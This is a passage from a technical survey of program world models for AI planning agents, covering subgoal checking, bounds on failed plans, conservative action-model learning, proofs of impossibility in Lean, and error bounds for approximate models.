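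Engineers who verify hardware and software use a similar search, but they look for a bad state instead of a goal. In bounded model checking, a program searches for a sequence of steps, up to some maximum length, that leads a system into a bad state. Finding one proves that the system is faulty, but finding none proves that it is safe only if the maximum is high enough that longer sequences need not be checked. *Linear Encodings of Bounded LTL Model Checking* calls the smallest such maximum the completeness threshold. When the property is that a bad state never occurs, the threshold is at most the length of the longest path from the start that never repeats a state. For the draft with only turns, that path has three actions.

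For larger worlds, such bounds are often useless in practice. A Twin frame has 4,096 cells with 16 possible colours each, or $2^{16384}$ possible frames. Most are unreachable, but the agent doesn't know in advance which ones. Showing that a plan reaches a goal takes only one path, so it is much easier than showing that no plan ever leads to a forbidden state, which takes a complete search or a mathematical argument that covers all the states.

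### Checking one subgoal at a time

Long plans become easier to find if the agent divides them into stages and checks each stage separately. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes TheoryCoder, a system that plans on two levels. The upper level consists of abstract actions in PDDL, such as "move to the flag", each with preconditions and stated effects. A classical planner arranges these actions into a high-level plan. The lower level is a program world model in Python, which a language model writes from observations.

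For each abstract action, TheoryCoder runs a breadth-first search in the Python program. A checker function tests whether the abstract action's effects hold in each state the search visits. If the abstract action is "move the agent to the flag", the effect is `overlapping(agent, flag)`, and the corresponding Python predicate compares their coordinates. With the agent at (4, 3) and the flag at (4, 4), the effect is false at first and true after the action "up". The search stops there, and TheoryCoder starts a new search for the next abstract action. It then joins the action sequences it has found into one plan.

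The door-and-key level divides naturally into three steps:

| Step | Promised effect | Actions found |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up the key | the agent is holding the key | pick up |
| Unlock the door | the door is unlocked | turn left, toggle |
| Move to the goal | the agent is on the goal square | move forward, move forward, turn right, move forward |

These are the same seven actions as before. With this high-level plan, the agent would find them even in the program that lacks the locked-door rule, because the first search can't end until the agent holds the key and the second can't end until the door is unlocked. The abstract actions supply the knowledge that the Python program lacks. In TheoryCoder, people wrote the abstract actions and the Python predicates by hand, and the system learned only the transition function.

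Dividing the search can save a lot of time. If each state has four possible actions, there are about a trillion action sequences of length 20, but two separate searches of length 10 cover only about two million in total. In Sokoban, Ahmed and colleagues used an abstract action for pushing one box into a hole. On the first level, planning took 25 seconds with this subgoal and did not finish within the 500-second limit without it. On the second level, it took 0.4 seconds with the subgoal and 150 seconds without it.

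However, each search stops at the first state that has the promised effects, even if that state makes a later step impossible. In Sokoban, the agent could push one box into a hole after getting another permanently stuck in a corner. Ahmed and colleagues therefore added a second effect, that no box is stuck. The joined plan also need not be the shortest, since the best way to complete one stage can be a poor start for the next.

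When a search finds no actions for a step, TheoryCoder treats this as a sign that the transition function is wrong and explores to find the error. Ahmed and colleagues note that this inference assumes the planner ran for long enough. The same difficulty arises with Twin's `None`.

The successor, TheoryCoder-2, also learns the upper level. In *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (Ahmed, Irie and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes both the abstract actions and the Python predicates that test their effects. The prompt for the predicates includes the PDDL files, the raw state, the current transition function and a description of the game. TheoryCoder-2 solved two of three harder levels of BabyAI, a family of grid tasks with keys and doors, and none of the systems it was compared with solved both of those two. The comparison doesn't isolate the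 effect of checking subgoals, because the systems also differ in how they learn and reuse knowledge.

When predicates are learned, every stage of a plan can have a wrong goal. In BabyAI, the state originally stored doors under names that changed with their condition, such as `locked_blue_door` and `open_blue_door`. The language model wrote predicates that would be correct only if open doors disappeared from the state. If such a predicate looks for `blue_door` and counts the door as open when it finds no object with that name, it will be true from the start. The search for "open the door" will then return an empty plan, and the next search will begin with the door still locked. If the predicate instead returns false for a missing object, like the example in TheoryCoder-2's prompt, it will never be true, and the search will find no plan however good the transition function is. When Ahmed and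 colleagues changed the state to store each door as one object with separate true-or-false fields for closed and locked, TheoryCoder-2 consistently wrote correct predicates.

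## Why a plan that passes in the model can fail in the environment

Because of the optimism constraint, WorldCoder keeps revising its program until the planner finds a path to the goal, whether or not the environment contains one. Finding a plan is therefore hardly any independent evidence that the goal is reachable in fact. Bayes' rule, written with odds, shows why:

$$\frac{P(\text{reachable} \mid \text{plan})}{P(\text{unreachable} \mid \text{plan})} = \frac{P(\text{plan} \mid \text{reachable})}{P(\text{plan} \mid \text{unreachable})} \times \frac{P(\text{reachable})}{P(\text{unreachable})}.$$

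The first factor on the right compares how often the agent would end up with a plan when the goal is reachable and when it isn't. Suppose it would do so in 95% of levels in the first case and 90% in the second. Someone who gave the goal a 50% chance of being reachable should then raise that to only 51% after learning that the agent has a plan.

In the five-by-five level without its key, no sequence of actions leads to the green square. But as long as no record shows a locked door stopping the agent, the language model can meet the constraint by letting agents walk through locked doors in the world model. Even in the UnlockPickup run, where the goal was reachable, four plans passed in the model and failed in the environment before one succeeded.

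### An upper limit on failed plans

Tang and colleagues prove a theorem about how soon such failures come to an end. Under its assumptions, the agent reaches the goal within

$$D_{S,A,T} \times (K + 1)$$

actions. Here $D_{S,A,T}$ is the diameter of the environment, which has nothing to do with the set of records $D$. To find the diameter, take every pair of states, find the shortest path from one to the other, and keep the length of the longest of these paths.

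$K$, the logical dimensionality, measures how much the agent might have to learn. A set of records is mutually independent if, for each record, some program in the agent's class of possible programs gets that record wrong and all the others right. $K$ is the size of the largest such set. Suppose only three rules are in doubt: whether locked doors block the agent, whether keys block it, and whether opening a locked door takes a key. The class then contains eight programs. One record about each rule makes an independent set of three, which is the largest possible, so $K$ is 3. A second record of a locked door stopping the agent would not enlarge the set, because every program that gets it wrong also gets the first one wrong.

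With a diameter of 20 and a $K$ of 10, the limit is $20 \times 11 = 220$ actions, which is enough for eleven plans of 20 actions each, ten of which may fail.

The proof goes as follows:

1. The current program reproduces every record and contains a path to the goal. The agent follows that path.
2. If every prediction along the path is right, including the reward, the agent succeeds. The program may still be wrong about things that the path never touches.
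3. Otherwise, the first wrong prediction is a counterexample. The current program reproduced all the earlier records but not this one, so the earlier records did not already imply it.
4. The largest independent set of records therefore grows by one with each failure. It cannot grow beyond $K$, so the agent succeeds after at most $K$ failures.

The theorem assumes a deterministic environment, since otherwise two records could contradict each other and no program would fit both. It also assumes an optimal planner, but the timeouts in the 2026 rerun show that one is not always available. Finally, it assumes that the agent's class of programs includes the true rules.

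This last assumption conflicts with keeping $K$ small. Python can express almost any rule, so the class almost certainly contains the true rules, but it also contains programs that are wrong only for one action in one state. In a world with 100 states, seven actions and a diameter of 20, such programs make all 700 state-action pairs independent, which raises the limit to 14,020 actions. The theorem then guarantees little more than that the agent will succeed once it has tried every action in every state. WorldCoder needed no more than 100 actions for UnlockPickup because the language model proposes sensible rules, which the theorem does not cover.

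### Mistakes that the agent cannot undo

The theorem also requires a finite diameter, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. If the agent can push a box into a corner and never get it out, it can't return to the earlier states, so the diameter and the limit are both infinite. An agent whose program lacks the rule that boxes can't be pulled may learn the rule by getting a box stuck, but by then it can no longer solve the level. Many real environments, unlike games, can't be restarted after such a mistake.

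Taken literally, the definition excludes even the door-and-key level, because MiniGrid has no action that locks a door again. The proof also works under a weaker condition, that the goal stays reachable from every state the agent can get into, if the agent applies the optimism constraint to its current state after a failure. Tang and colleagues state the constraint only for the state at the start of the episode.

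### Two gaps in the proof

Even with these assumptions, the limit can be too low. The diameter measures shortest paths in the environment, but the agent follows the shortest path in its program, which can be much longer.

Suppose an agent is on the first square of a 100-square corridor and its goal is the last square. It can step right or jump straight to any square, so every square is one action away from every other and the diameter is 1. The class contains just two programs, one in which jumping works and one in which it does nothing, and the agent starts with the second. Its shortest plan is to step right 99 times. Every prediction is correct, so no counterexample appears, and the agent arrives after 99 actions. The theorem would allow at most $1 \times (2+1) = 3$ actions, since $K$ can't exceed the number of programs in the class.

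The other gap is in step 4. Each counterexample is independent of the records before it, but it can make those earlier records redundant. Suppose a door has 100 numbered levers, and every lever from some unknown number upward opens it. If only lever 100 works, an optimistic agent might try the levers in order from 1 and fail 99 times. Yet no two of these failures are mutually independent, since any program that correctly predicts that lever 2 fails also predicts that lever 1 fails. The largest independent set has two records, one of a lever that fails and one of a lever that works. With one-pull plans, the theorem would therefore guarantee success within three pulls, although the agent might need 100.

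Both gaps have a repair. Let $L$ be the length of the longest plan the agent follows, and let $E$ be the length of the longest sequence of records in which each one is independent of those before it. The agent then succeeds within

$$L \times (E + 1)$$

actions. For the levers, $E$ is about 100, as it should be. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Deterministic Systems with Value Function Generalization* (2013) uses a closely related measure, the eluder dimension, to limit the number of episodes in which an optimistic learner does worse than optimal.

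The repaired limit still only promises success after a bounded number of failures. It gives no probability that the next plan will work.

### How planners exploit errors

An agent without an optimism constraint has a milder version of the same problem, because its planner also selects action sequences with a high predicted return. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) calls a planner "an adversarial consumer of its own model". Such a planner systematically finds the places where the model overestimates the return.

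A rough calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that none of 1,000 candidate plans would work, and that the program wrongly accepts each with a probability of 0.1%, independently of the others. A search through all of them has a 63% chance ($1 - 0.999^{1000}$) of finding at least one false solution. The program would do very well in a test on randomly chosen plans, but the agent carries out a plan that the search selected because the program accepted it.

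Missing obstacles are especially easy to exploit, as in the five-action plan through the locked door. They are also common. *VisualPatchWorld* (2026) tested 48 programs that three language models had written for an environment with two rooms connected only by a door. The test put the agent beside the wall and pushed it into the wall five times. The simulator blocked every push, but 43 of the programs let the agent through every time, and the other five did not model the wall either.

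### Situations that the records do not cover

Replay consistency is meant to prevent such errors, but it only covers transitions the agent has already seen. Skoutnev and colleagues measured how well Twin's programs predicted transitions the agent had not yet seen. Before most actions, the harness stored a fingerprint of the predicted next frame, so nobody could change the prediction afterward. A prediction counted as exact only if all 4,096 cells matched.

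After the runs, they also tested each game's final program on actions the agent had not taken. They replayed the agent's recorded actions in the real game engine to return to states it had visited, tried other actions there, and compared the results with the program's predictions.

| Pairs of a state and an action | Number tested | Predicted exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Seen before, during play | 635 | 94.8% |
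| Seen for the first time, during play | 10,392 | 79.0% |
| Never taken, tested with the final program | 20,790 | 70.1% |

The 70.1% is lower even though the final programs included every repair, likely in part because the agent mostly took actions that were part of a plan, and so relied on rules it had already worked out. It had no reason to study many of the untried actions. Even these tests stay close to the agent's experience, since they begin in states it had visited and use kinds of action it had used elsewhere in the game.

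A program that reproduces every record should be right whenever the same frame and action recur with the same result. Most of the 33 misses behind the 94.8% therefore presumably occurred when the same frame and action led to a different result than before. If so, the frame did not contain everything that determined the result, and no function of the frame alone could have been right both times.

The averages hide large differences between games. The final programs for tu93 and wa30 had nearly the same replay consistency, with the wa30 program reproducing 712 of 713 recorded transitions. But the tu93 program predicted 98.8% of the untried pairs exactly, while the wa30 program predicted only 9.9%.

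In another game, bp35, the screen shows about 11 of the map's 28 rows, and the program predicts empty space for any part of the map that no frame has shown yet. Over 54 camera movements, this prediction matched 55% of the pixels but only 0.1% of the geometry, such as platforms and hazards. A plan through an unseen part of the map would meet no obstacles in the program. Twin dealt with this by using one action to look at each new place and then storing what the screen showed.

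### From single steps to whole plans

If errors were independent, as in the earlier calculation for twenty-step runs, Twin's accuracies would give these chances of predicting all seven steps of the door-and-key plan correctly:

| Accuracy per step | All seven steps right |
|---|---|
| 94.8% | 69% |
| 79.0% | 19% |
| 70.1% | 8% |

To have a 90% chance of getting all seven right, a program would need an accuracy of 98.5% per step.

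Treating errors at different steps as independent is only a rough assumption, because they come from particular wrong rules in the program. A plan may fail every time if it depends on one of these rules, but it has no errors if it never uses them. Suppose half of all plans are in a game like tu93 and half are in one like wa30. The average accuracy per step is about 54%, so if errors were independent, only 1.4% of seven-step runs would be entirely right. But 92% of the runs in the first game and almost none in the second would be entirely right, or 46% overall.

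A plan can also still work when the predicted frame is inexact. In the game cd82, the final program got 43% of the untried pairs wrong, but 90% of the disagreement was in 11 cells of a progress bar along the bottom edge.

Testing whole plans is therefore more informative. The search in Twin's final programs found 107 plans from states six actions before a win. Skoutnev and colleagues carried them out in the real engine, and 82 won. Those states lay on a route that Twin had already completed, so a program might have done well by storing that route. But the search also found 84 plans from 150 states that had not occurred in the run, and 65 of those won. In both tests about 77% of the plans that passed in the program worked in the engine, far more than the single-step figures would suggest.

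The 77% was measured under favourable conditions, because these programs had already been through all their repairs and the searches began close to a win or to states the agent knew. It also combines two of the three links, since some plans failed because the goal predicate became true too early.

### Programs that pass on random play

Many researchers test a program on randomly played games before a planner uses it. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) examines what such a test can miss. The main experiment uses a chess-like game on a five-by-five board, in which a player wins by capturing the opponent's general. Aguilar Martín added a tie-break that gives the win to the player with more pieces if both generals are still alive after 100 moves.

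The tie-break decided only 76 of 3,000 random games, or 2.5%, because random players usually lose their generals early, but it decided about half of the games between competent planners. A program without the tie-break can therefore reproduce every transition in a sample of random games and still be wrong about the endings of many real games. A planner using such a program against an opponent with the correct rules scored 0.404 points per game, counting a draw as half a point. A planner with the correct program scored 0.495. Each figure comes from 2,400 games. The faulty program was right about at least 98% of the states that its own planner visited, and the few it got wrong were the ones that decided games, so measuring accuracy in the visited states would not have revealed much either.

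The chance that a random test misses a rule is easy to calculate. If the rule matters in a fraction $r$ of random games, all $N$ games in the test miss it with probability

$$(1 - r)^N.$$

For $r = 2.53\%$, this probability is 36% with 40 games, 4.6% with 120 and 0.6% with 200. Multiplying it by the points lost per game when the model lacks the rule gives the expected loss from this source. With 40 games, that is $0.36 \times 0.091$, or about 0.03 points per game.

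The same pattern appeared when a language model wrote the programs from rules that omitted the tie-break. Nine of 20 programs passed the test, all in runs where the tie-break had decided none of the sampled games. These nine scored 0.345 on average, compared with 0.499 for the correct program in the same runs. The test detected the omission whenever the sample included a game decided by the tie-break.

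Detecting the missing rule did not lead to a repair. In 120 further runs, with samples of up to 200 games, two versions of GPT-5.4 never added the tie-break. They also failed to add it in another 12 runs where the error messages included the correct results, although in nine of those they got everything else right. When the written rules included the tie-break, they implemented it at once. This failure is not a general limit of language models, since Twin's newer model learned all its rules from interaction. Aguilar Martín's models were given written rules, which may have made them less likely to add another.

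For small games with complete written rules, every program that passed the random test was also entirely or almost entirely correct in the states that planners visited. For tic-tac-toe, Aguilar Martín checked all 5,478 reachable states and found no error that could affect a planner. In Connect Four, the rules that mattered to a planner also came up often in random games.

Beacon, a game that Aguilar Martín built for the purpose, is at the other extreme. Each player has to make eight safe moves in a row to reach the final round. Two players moving at random get there with probability $1/2^{16}$, or once in 65,536 games, while a competent pair always does. A program that misjudged the opponent's hidden type only in the final round passed a test on 2,000 random games without error, then lost all 1,200 games it played. Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with a game between competent planners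 exposed the error. But those planners need a correct copy of the game, which an agent in an unknown environment does not have.

These cases fit an inequality that Aguilar Martín proves. Let $W(M)$ be the expected score, between 0 and 1, of a planner that uses the correct program, and $W(\hat{M})$ its score with a faulty one. Let $E$ now stand for the set of questions that the faulty program answers wrongly, such as what follows from a certain move in a certain position, and let $\mu(E)$ be the probability that the planner's search asks at least one of them during a game. Then

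$$|W(M) - W(\hat{M})| \le \mu(E).$$

Two planners with the same random numbers behave identically until the search reaches a case that the model gets wrong. The relevant measure is therefore how often the planner's own search runs into an error, including in futures it simulates but never reaches. A random test measures how often random play runs into one, which can be very different.

WorldCoder and Twin have one advantage here, because most of their records come from carrying out their own plans and so cover situations that earlier plans led to. But the next plan may depend on a rule that the language model has just written to make the goal reachable and that no record tests.

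### Whether a passed check predicts success

If checking a plan is useful, plans that pass should succeed more often than plans that fail. *Verify2Act* (Eze and Crick, 2026) reports a case where they did not. A robot arm moved coloured blocks in six kinds of task, with ten attempts at each. A language model proposed three plans, a neural world model predicted the visual result of each, and a second network, the critic, judged whether the predicted result met the goal. If no plan passed after two rounds of replanning, the robot carried one out anyway, so the success rates of plans that passed and plans that failed can be compared.

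With a world model called RLA-WM, 59% of the verified plans succeeded, compared with 67% of the unverified ones. There were only 60 attempts in total, so the difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that passing the check helped.

About 95% of the plans were correct, meaning they would have reached the goal if every movement had worked. Most failures happened because the gripper dropped or misplaced a block, which checking the plan did not cover. A single movement succeeded 73% of the time, so a correct plan with two movements would work only about 53% of the time.

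The check also failed to verify many correct plans. It left 38% of the plans unverified, but at most 5% of all plans were wrong, so at least five in six of the unverified plans were correct. With Eze and Crick's own world model, every plan the robot carried out had passed the check and was correct, and the success rate rose from 62% to 83%. Avoiding wrong plans can explain only about five points of that increase. The rest came from fewer slips, although the robot's movement skills were the same.

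For a cleaner comparison, Eze and Crick took 42 real scenes, used simulation to determine which plans were correct, and ranked the plans with each world model. After the camera images were aligned with the training data, a correct plan ranked first in 97.6% of scenes with their model and 71.4% with RLA-WM, compared with about 6% for a random choice. RLA-WM's predictions therefore contained useful information about the plans, although its results on the robot did not show this.

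Unlike this system, a program world model has no critic that estimates whether a blurred prediction meets the goal, because the goal predicate gives a definite answer for the predicted state. A wrong verdict can be traced to a particular line of code, and the same plan always gets the same verdict. When the program is exactly right, planning in it is as good as planning in the environment. In Schwoebel and colleagues' simulated software project, a planner that looked three steps ahead scored 7.5 with either the program or the true rules. A simple rule of thumb without any model scored 5.0, and random actions scored 3.8. The planner scored 0.0 when it used a language model to predict each next state and looked two steps ahead. That score partly reflects replies that the software couldn't read, but it suggests that planning with a bad enough model can be worse than not planning at all.

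For programs between these extremes, average accuracy only partly predicts whether plans succeed. *VisualPatchWorld* found that programs with lower prediction error led to better plans on three of its four tasks. On the fourth, a block-pushing task, the program with the lowest error produced no successful plans, because no program written in a single attempt modelled how contact stops or moves the block.

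Writing the world model as code would not have prevented the robot's slips either. In a grid game, "pick up" does exactly what the rules specify, so a correct program accounts for everything that can happen when the plan runs. A program that models the robot with actions like "put the red block on the blue block" would predict success every time, unless it also modelled the gripper or assigned probabilities to possible next states instead of predicting one.

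## When a check in the model does carry over to the environment

A plan can work even if most of the program is wrong, because the check relies only on the transitions that the plan uses. Let $a_1, \dots, a_k$ be the plan, and let $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_k$ be the states that the environment really goes through when the agent carries it out. In a deterministic environment, a plan that passes the check is certain to work if three conditions hold:

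1. The recorded starting state is right: $\hat{s}_0 = s_0$.
2. The program is right about every step of the plan: $\hat{T}(s_{i-1}, a_i) = s_i$ for each $i$ from 1 to $k$.
3. The predicate is right about the last state: if $\hat{g}(s_k)$ is true, so is $g(s_k)$.

The proof is by induction. The simulated run starts in the real starting state. Whenever the simulated and real states are the same before an action, condition 2 makes them the same after it. The two runs therefore go through the same states, and the simulated run ends in $s_k$. Since $\hat{g}$ was true there in the check, the real goal holds by condition 3.

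The program without the locked-door rule meets condition 2 for the seven-action plan, in which the agent unlocks the door before walking through it. The program fails condition 2 at the second action of the five-action plan.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since a plan can survive harmless mispredictions like the progress bar in cd82.

It is hard to know before acting that condition 2 holds. If the record contains every transition in the plan and the recorded states leave out nothing that matters, replay consistency is enough. Such a plan can still be new, since it can join pieces of different episodes that pass through the same state. But one extra object in the agent's hand can make a state different from every recorded one. To say anything about new states, we need an assumption about the form of the rules.

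### Permitting only what the evidence guarantees

Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, studied agents whose actions must not fail. Their example is a team of nano-bots that delivers a drug inside a human body and could not stop to plan again. Such an agent can't explore, so it learns from recordings of plans that someone else has carried out successfully.

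They assume that states are sets of facts and that actions work as in STRIPS, each with a fixed list of preconditions and a fixed list of effects. The learner goes through all recorded transitions $(s, a, s')$ of an action $a$ and sets

$$\widehat{\mathrm{pre}}(a) = \bigcap s, \qquad \widehat{\mathrm{eff}}(a) = \bigcup\, (s' \setminus s).$$

An action's learned preconditions are all the facts that were true every time someone took the action, and its learned effects are all the changes anyone has seen it make, so the resulting model is conservative.

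Every plan found in this model works, because the learned preconditions rule out two kinds of failure. The first is an action that the model allows but that would fail in the environment. An action's real preconditions held each time it succeeded, so they are all among the learned ones, and the model never allows the action without them. The second is an unnoticed effect. For example, turning right might also open the door, but the door was already open before every recorded right turn. "The door is open" is then a learned precondition, so the model allows a right turn only when the door is open and the hidden effect would change nothing.

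To run this on the door-and-key level, we can describe a state by four variables: the agent's square, the direction it faces, what it holds, and the door's status. We also have to split the actions, because "move forward" has different effects on different squares. Each step from one square to the next becomes a separate action, and so does each turn from one direction to another.

In the first demonstration, someone carries out the seven-action plan. In the second, the door is open from the start, and the agent walks to the goal without touching the key. This is what the learner requires before it permits each action:

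| Action | After the first demonstration | After both | Really required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the key | at (1, 2), facing down, empty-handed, door locked | the same | at (1, 2), facing down, empty-handed |
| Turn left, from down to right | at (1, 2), facing down, holding the key, door locked | at (1, 2), facing down | facing down |
| Unlock the door | at (1, 2), facing right, holding the key, door locked | the same | the same |
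| Step into the doorway | at (1, 2), facing right, holding the key, door open | at (1, 2), facing right, door open | the same |
| Step out of the doorway | at (2, 2), facing right, holding the key, door open | at (2, 2), facing right, door open | at (2, 2), facing right |
| Turn right, from right to down | at (3, 2), facing right, holding the key, door open | at (3, 2), facing right, door open | facing right |
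| Step onto the goal square | at (3, 2), facing down, holding the key, door open | at (3, 2), facing down, door open | at (3, 2), facing down |

After both demonstrations, the planner finds the seven-action plan for the locked door and the five-action plan for the open one. No one will ever record a successful step through a locked door, so "door open" stays on the list and the planner can never find the five-action plan for the locked door.

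The planner also fails to find a plan for a task that can be done. If the door is open from the start and the goal is to reach the square with the key in hand, six actions are enough. But the two demonstrations include only one key pickup, and the door was locked at the time. The model therefore allows the key to be picked up only when the door is locked, and it has no action that locks a door.

Unlike a conservative learner, WorldCoder can start with no demonstrations. It learns about locked doors through failed attempts, and the repaired theorem limits how many it makes. A conservative learner has no failed attempts, but it refuses some tasks and depends on someone else to provide demonstrations, without which it has no actions to take.

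A better algorithm could not avoid these refusals. Juba, Le and Stern (2021) prove in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* that no safe model consistent with the same recordings permits more than this one. The recordings don't rule out any fact on the list as a real precondition, so a guarantee has to allow for all of them. Only more evidence or a stronger assumption can shorten the list.

### How much evidence, and under what assumptions

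Stern and Juba also limit how often the planner will refuse a task. Suppose the demonstrations and the new tasks come from the same source. Then with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the planner fails to find a plan for at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of new tasks if the number of demonstrations $m$ satisfies

$$m \ge \frac{(2 \ln d)\,|A|}{\epsilon}\left(|X| + \log_2 \frac{2|A|}{\delta}\right).$$

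$|A|$ is the number of actions, $|X|$ the number of variables, and $d$ the largest number of values any variable can take. The door-and-key level has four variables, and the agent's square has seven possible values. After splitting, there are 22 actions: eight turns, twelve steps, picking up the key and unlocking the door. For $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula requires about 11,800 demonstrations.

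That is far more than a five-by-five grid should need, but the bound has to hold for any source of tasks, however unhelpful. In practice a few demonstrations are often enough. Juba and colleagues learn rules with parameters, such as "drive a truck from one place to another", so that evidence about one truck counts for all of them. On twelve domains from planning competitions, their algorithm recovered the true rules from at most two demonstrations. Using fewer demonstrations than the formula requires can lead to more refusals, but not to a plan that fails.

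That guarantee depends entirely on Juba and colleagues' assumptions that actions have deterministic effects, the agent observes the complete state, and preconditions and effects are plain lists of facts. They consider these assumptions reasonable for video games and for warehouses with reliable sensors.

Python rules need not have this form. For example, a gate might open if at least one of two levers is up. If one recording shows it opening with only the left lever up and another with only the right lever up, the learner drops both conditions because neither held both times. The conservative model then permits opening the gate with both levers down. A plan that does this will fail, even though the learner followed its procedure exactly.

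Effects that depend on the situation are also a problem. Mordoch, Scala and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects*, give the example of a flu medicine that causes an allergic reaction only in patients with a rare blood type. They prove that learning a useful safe model of such actions can take exponentially many observations. Their algorithm avoids this by assuming that each condition involves at most a small, known number of facts, and that each result of an action has only one possible condition. MiniGrid's "move forward" violates the second assumption, because the agent can arrive in the doorway from either side. Splitting the actions solved this in the example above, but whoever splits them must already know something about how the world works.

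Failed attempts also have to stay out of the recordings. In MiniGrid, a blocked step leaves the state unchanged. If someone recorded a blocked step at the locked door as an ordinary transition, the learner would drop "door open" from its list and lose the protection against walking into locked doors.

### Proving that nothing works

A proof that a goal is impossible needs a different condition, because it has to cover every path, including all those that nobody has tried. The two kinds of error in a model therefore have opposite effects:

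| Error in the model | Plan found in the model | Proof in the model that no plan exists |
|---|---|---|
| It allows something impossible, such as walking through a locked door | may fail | still holds for the environment |
| It leaves out something possible, such as picking up a key | still works | may be false for the environment |

In *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*, Aineto and Scala (2024) learn two models from the same evidence, one to show that a plan works and one to show that no plan exists. In their terms, a model is sound if all its transitions are real, and complete if it contains all the real transitions. The sound model is the conservative one described above. The complete model allows every transition permitted by at least one set of rules consistent with the evidence. Any plan in the sound model therefore works in the environment, and if the complete model contains no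 plan, none exists. When only the complete model contains a plan, the evidence doesn't settle whether a working plan exists.

Failed attempts are useful for the complete model. After the two demonstrations, stepping into the doorway can have at most three preconditions: being at (1, 2), facing right and having the door open. If the agent now tries the step from (1, 2), facing right, with the door locked, and fails, then the open door must be a real precondition, because it was the only one of the three missing.

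Until there are such failures, the complete model rules out very few actions. The learner doesn't use the meaning of action names, and neither demonstration rules out taking the step from (3, 2) to the goal square while standing at (1, 2). The complete model therefore lets the agent win in one action from behind the locked door. Showing that a level is impossible requires evidence about everything the agent might try, which a conservative agent would never collect itself.

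Pan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) obtained such proofs for ARC-AGI-3 games in *Algebraic World Model*. Their system, AWM, plays a game and writes Python rules, and it may not act while any rule contradicts a record. It then merges overlapping rules and translates the model into Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that software checks step by step. For all 183 levels of the public games, Lean replayed a winning run in the learned model and confirmed that the run reached the goal.

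The game lp85 gives a simple example of proving, without search, that a goal can't be reached. Its buttons move coloured tiles around, and the player wins when every slot holds a tile of the matching colour. AWM first described the buttons with eleven rules and later merged them into a single rule that every button rearranges tiles. Rearranging tiles never changes how many there are of each colour, so if someone recolours the only yellow tile on a level that has a yellow slot, no sequence of presses can win.

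Many levels are impossible only because the player has a limited budget. For these, AWM uses a function $V$ that never overestimates the remaining cost. It has to satisfy

$$V(w) \le \mathrm{cost}(w, a) + V(w')$$

for every legal action $a$ that leads from state $w$ to state $w'$, and $V(w) \le 0$ when $w$ is a goal. Adding up the inequalities along any winning run shows that the run costs at least $V(w_0)$, where $w_0$ is the starting state. In the door-and-key level, $V$ can be the length of the shortest remaining plan. It is 7 at the start, and no action lowers it by more than 1, so six actions can't be enough.

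To test this, Pan and colleagues built two levels of the game sc25 and set each budget one unit below the minimum needed to win. An exhaustive search of the real game had shown that the minimums were 19 and 36. They ran AWM three times on each level, and all six runs produced a valid Lean proof that the level was impossible in the learned model. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, with ordinary coding tools, produced no such proof in twelve runs.

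Four of AWM's six proofs were based on the right minimum cost. The other two put it at 20 instead of 19 and at 47 instead of 36, because the learned rules left out moves that the game allows. In one run, the rules didn't include that a block can collect fuel by growing onto it. In the other, they attributed a failed shot to limited range, when terrain had blocked it. Both conclusions about the test budgets happened to be true, but with a budget of 19, the first model would have yielded an equally valid proof that a winnable level was impossible. When Pan and colleagues told AWM only that a lower-cost win existed, it found both errors within four more attempts and proved the right bounds.

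### When an impossibility proof transfers

Pan and colleagues give a condition under which such a proof carries over to the environment. They call a model a sufficient cover if it reproduces, step by step, every optimal winning sequence in the environment. If a sufficient cover contains no win, the environment contains none either, because if the environment had a win, it would have an optimal one, and the model would reproduce it.

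Being a sufficient cover requires much less than reproducing every transition, but the agent can't check directly whether its model is one. Once the agent has proved that its model contains no win, the model is a sufficient cover exactly when the real level can't be won. If the real level can't be won, there are no optimal wins to reproduce, so any model is a sufficient cover, however inaccurate it is. If the real level can be won, a model without a win can't be a sufficient cover. The agent therefore needs some independent reason to trust its rules.

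To check whether the proofs for the two test levels carried over to the game, Pan and colleagues generated every real transition within the budget from the game's own code and tested whether the inequalities or invariants in AWM's proofs held for all of them. Five of the six proofs carried over, after the two repairs and after the researchers extended some proofs to cover transitions missing from the learned models. The sixth did not, although its bound of 19 was exactly right, because its model let the block collect fuel in places where the game does not and left out a refund.

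An agent in an unfamiliar environment can't run this check because it has no access to the environment's code, but it can look at which rules a proof uses and test those first. In another experiment, Pan and colleagues put one wrong rule into a model and asked Claude Opus 5.5 to find a real transition that contradicted it. On the first level, Claude succeeded in 16 of 42 runs without help. It succeeded in 29 of 42 with a list of the rules that the proof used, almost as many as the 30 when it was told which rule was wrong. The second level was much harder, with 1, 3 and 5 successes out of 21 in the same three conditions.

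### Models that are approximately right

So far the model has been either right or wrong about a transition. A model that predicts probabilities is usually a little wrong everywhere. The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, limits how much such errors can matter. Write $\hat{T}(s' \mid s, a)$ for the predicted probability of reaching state $s'$ and $T(s' \mid s, a)$ for the real one, and suppose that for every state and action

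$$\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{s'} \left|\hat{T}(s' \mid s, a) - T(s' \mid s, a)\right| \le \epsilon.$$

Let $\hat{P}$ be the predicted probability that a plan of $H$ actions reaches the goal, and $P$ the real one. Then

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le 1 - (1 - \epsilon)^H \le H\epsilon.$$

To see why, we can run the model and the environment side by side from the same state. Since their probabilities differ by at most $\epsilon$, we can link their random choices so that both move to the same next state with probability at least $1 - \epsilon$. Their states then match for all $H$ steps with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^H$, and the goal can hold in one but not the other only if their states differ at some step.

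For a model with $\epsilon = 1\%$ that predicts a 99% chance of success, the guarantee weakens quickly as plans get longer:

| Actions in the plan | Largest possible error | Real chance of success is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6.8 points | 92.2% |
| 20 | 18.2 points | 80.8% |
| 100 | 63.4 points | 35.6% |
| 500 | 99.3 points | no guarantee |

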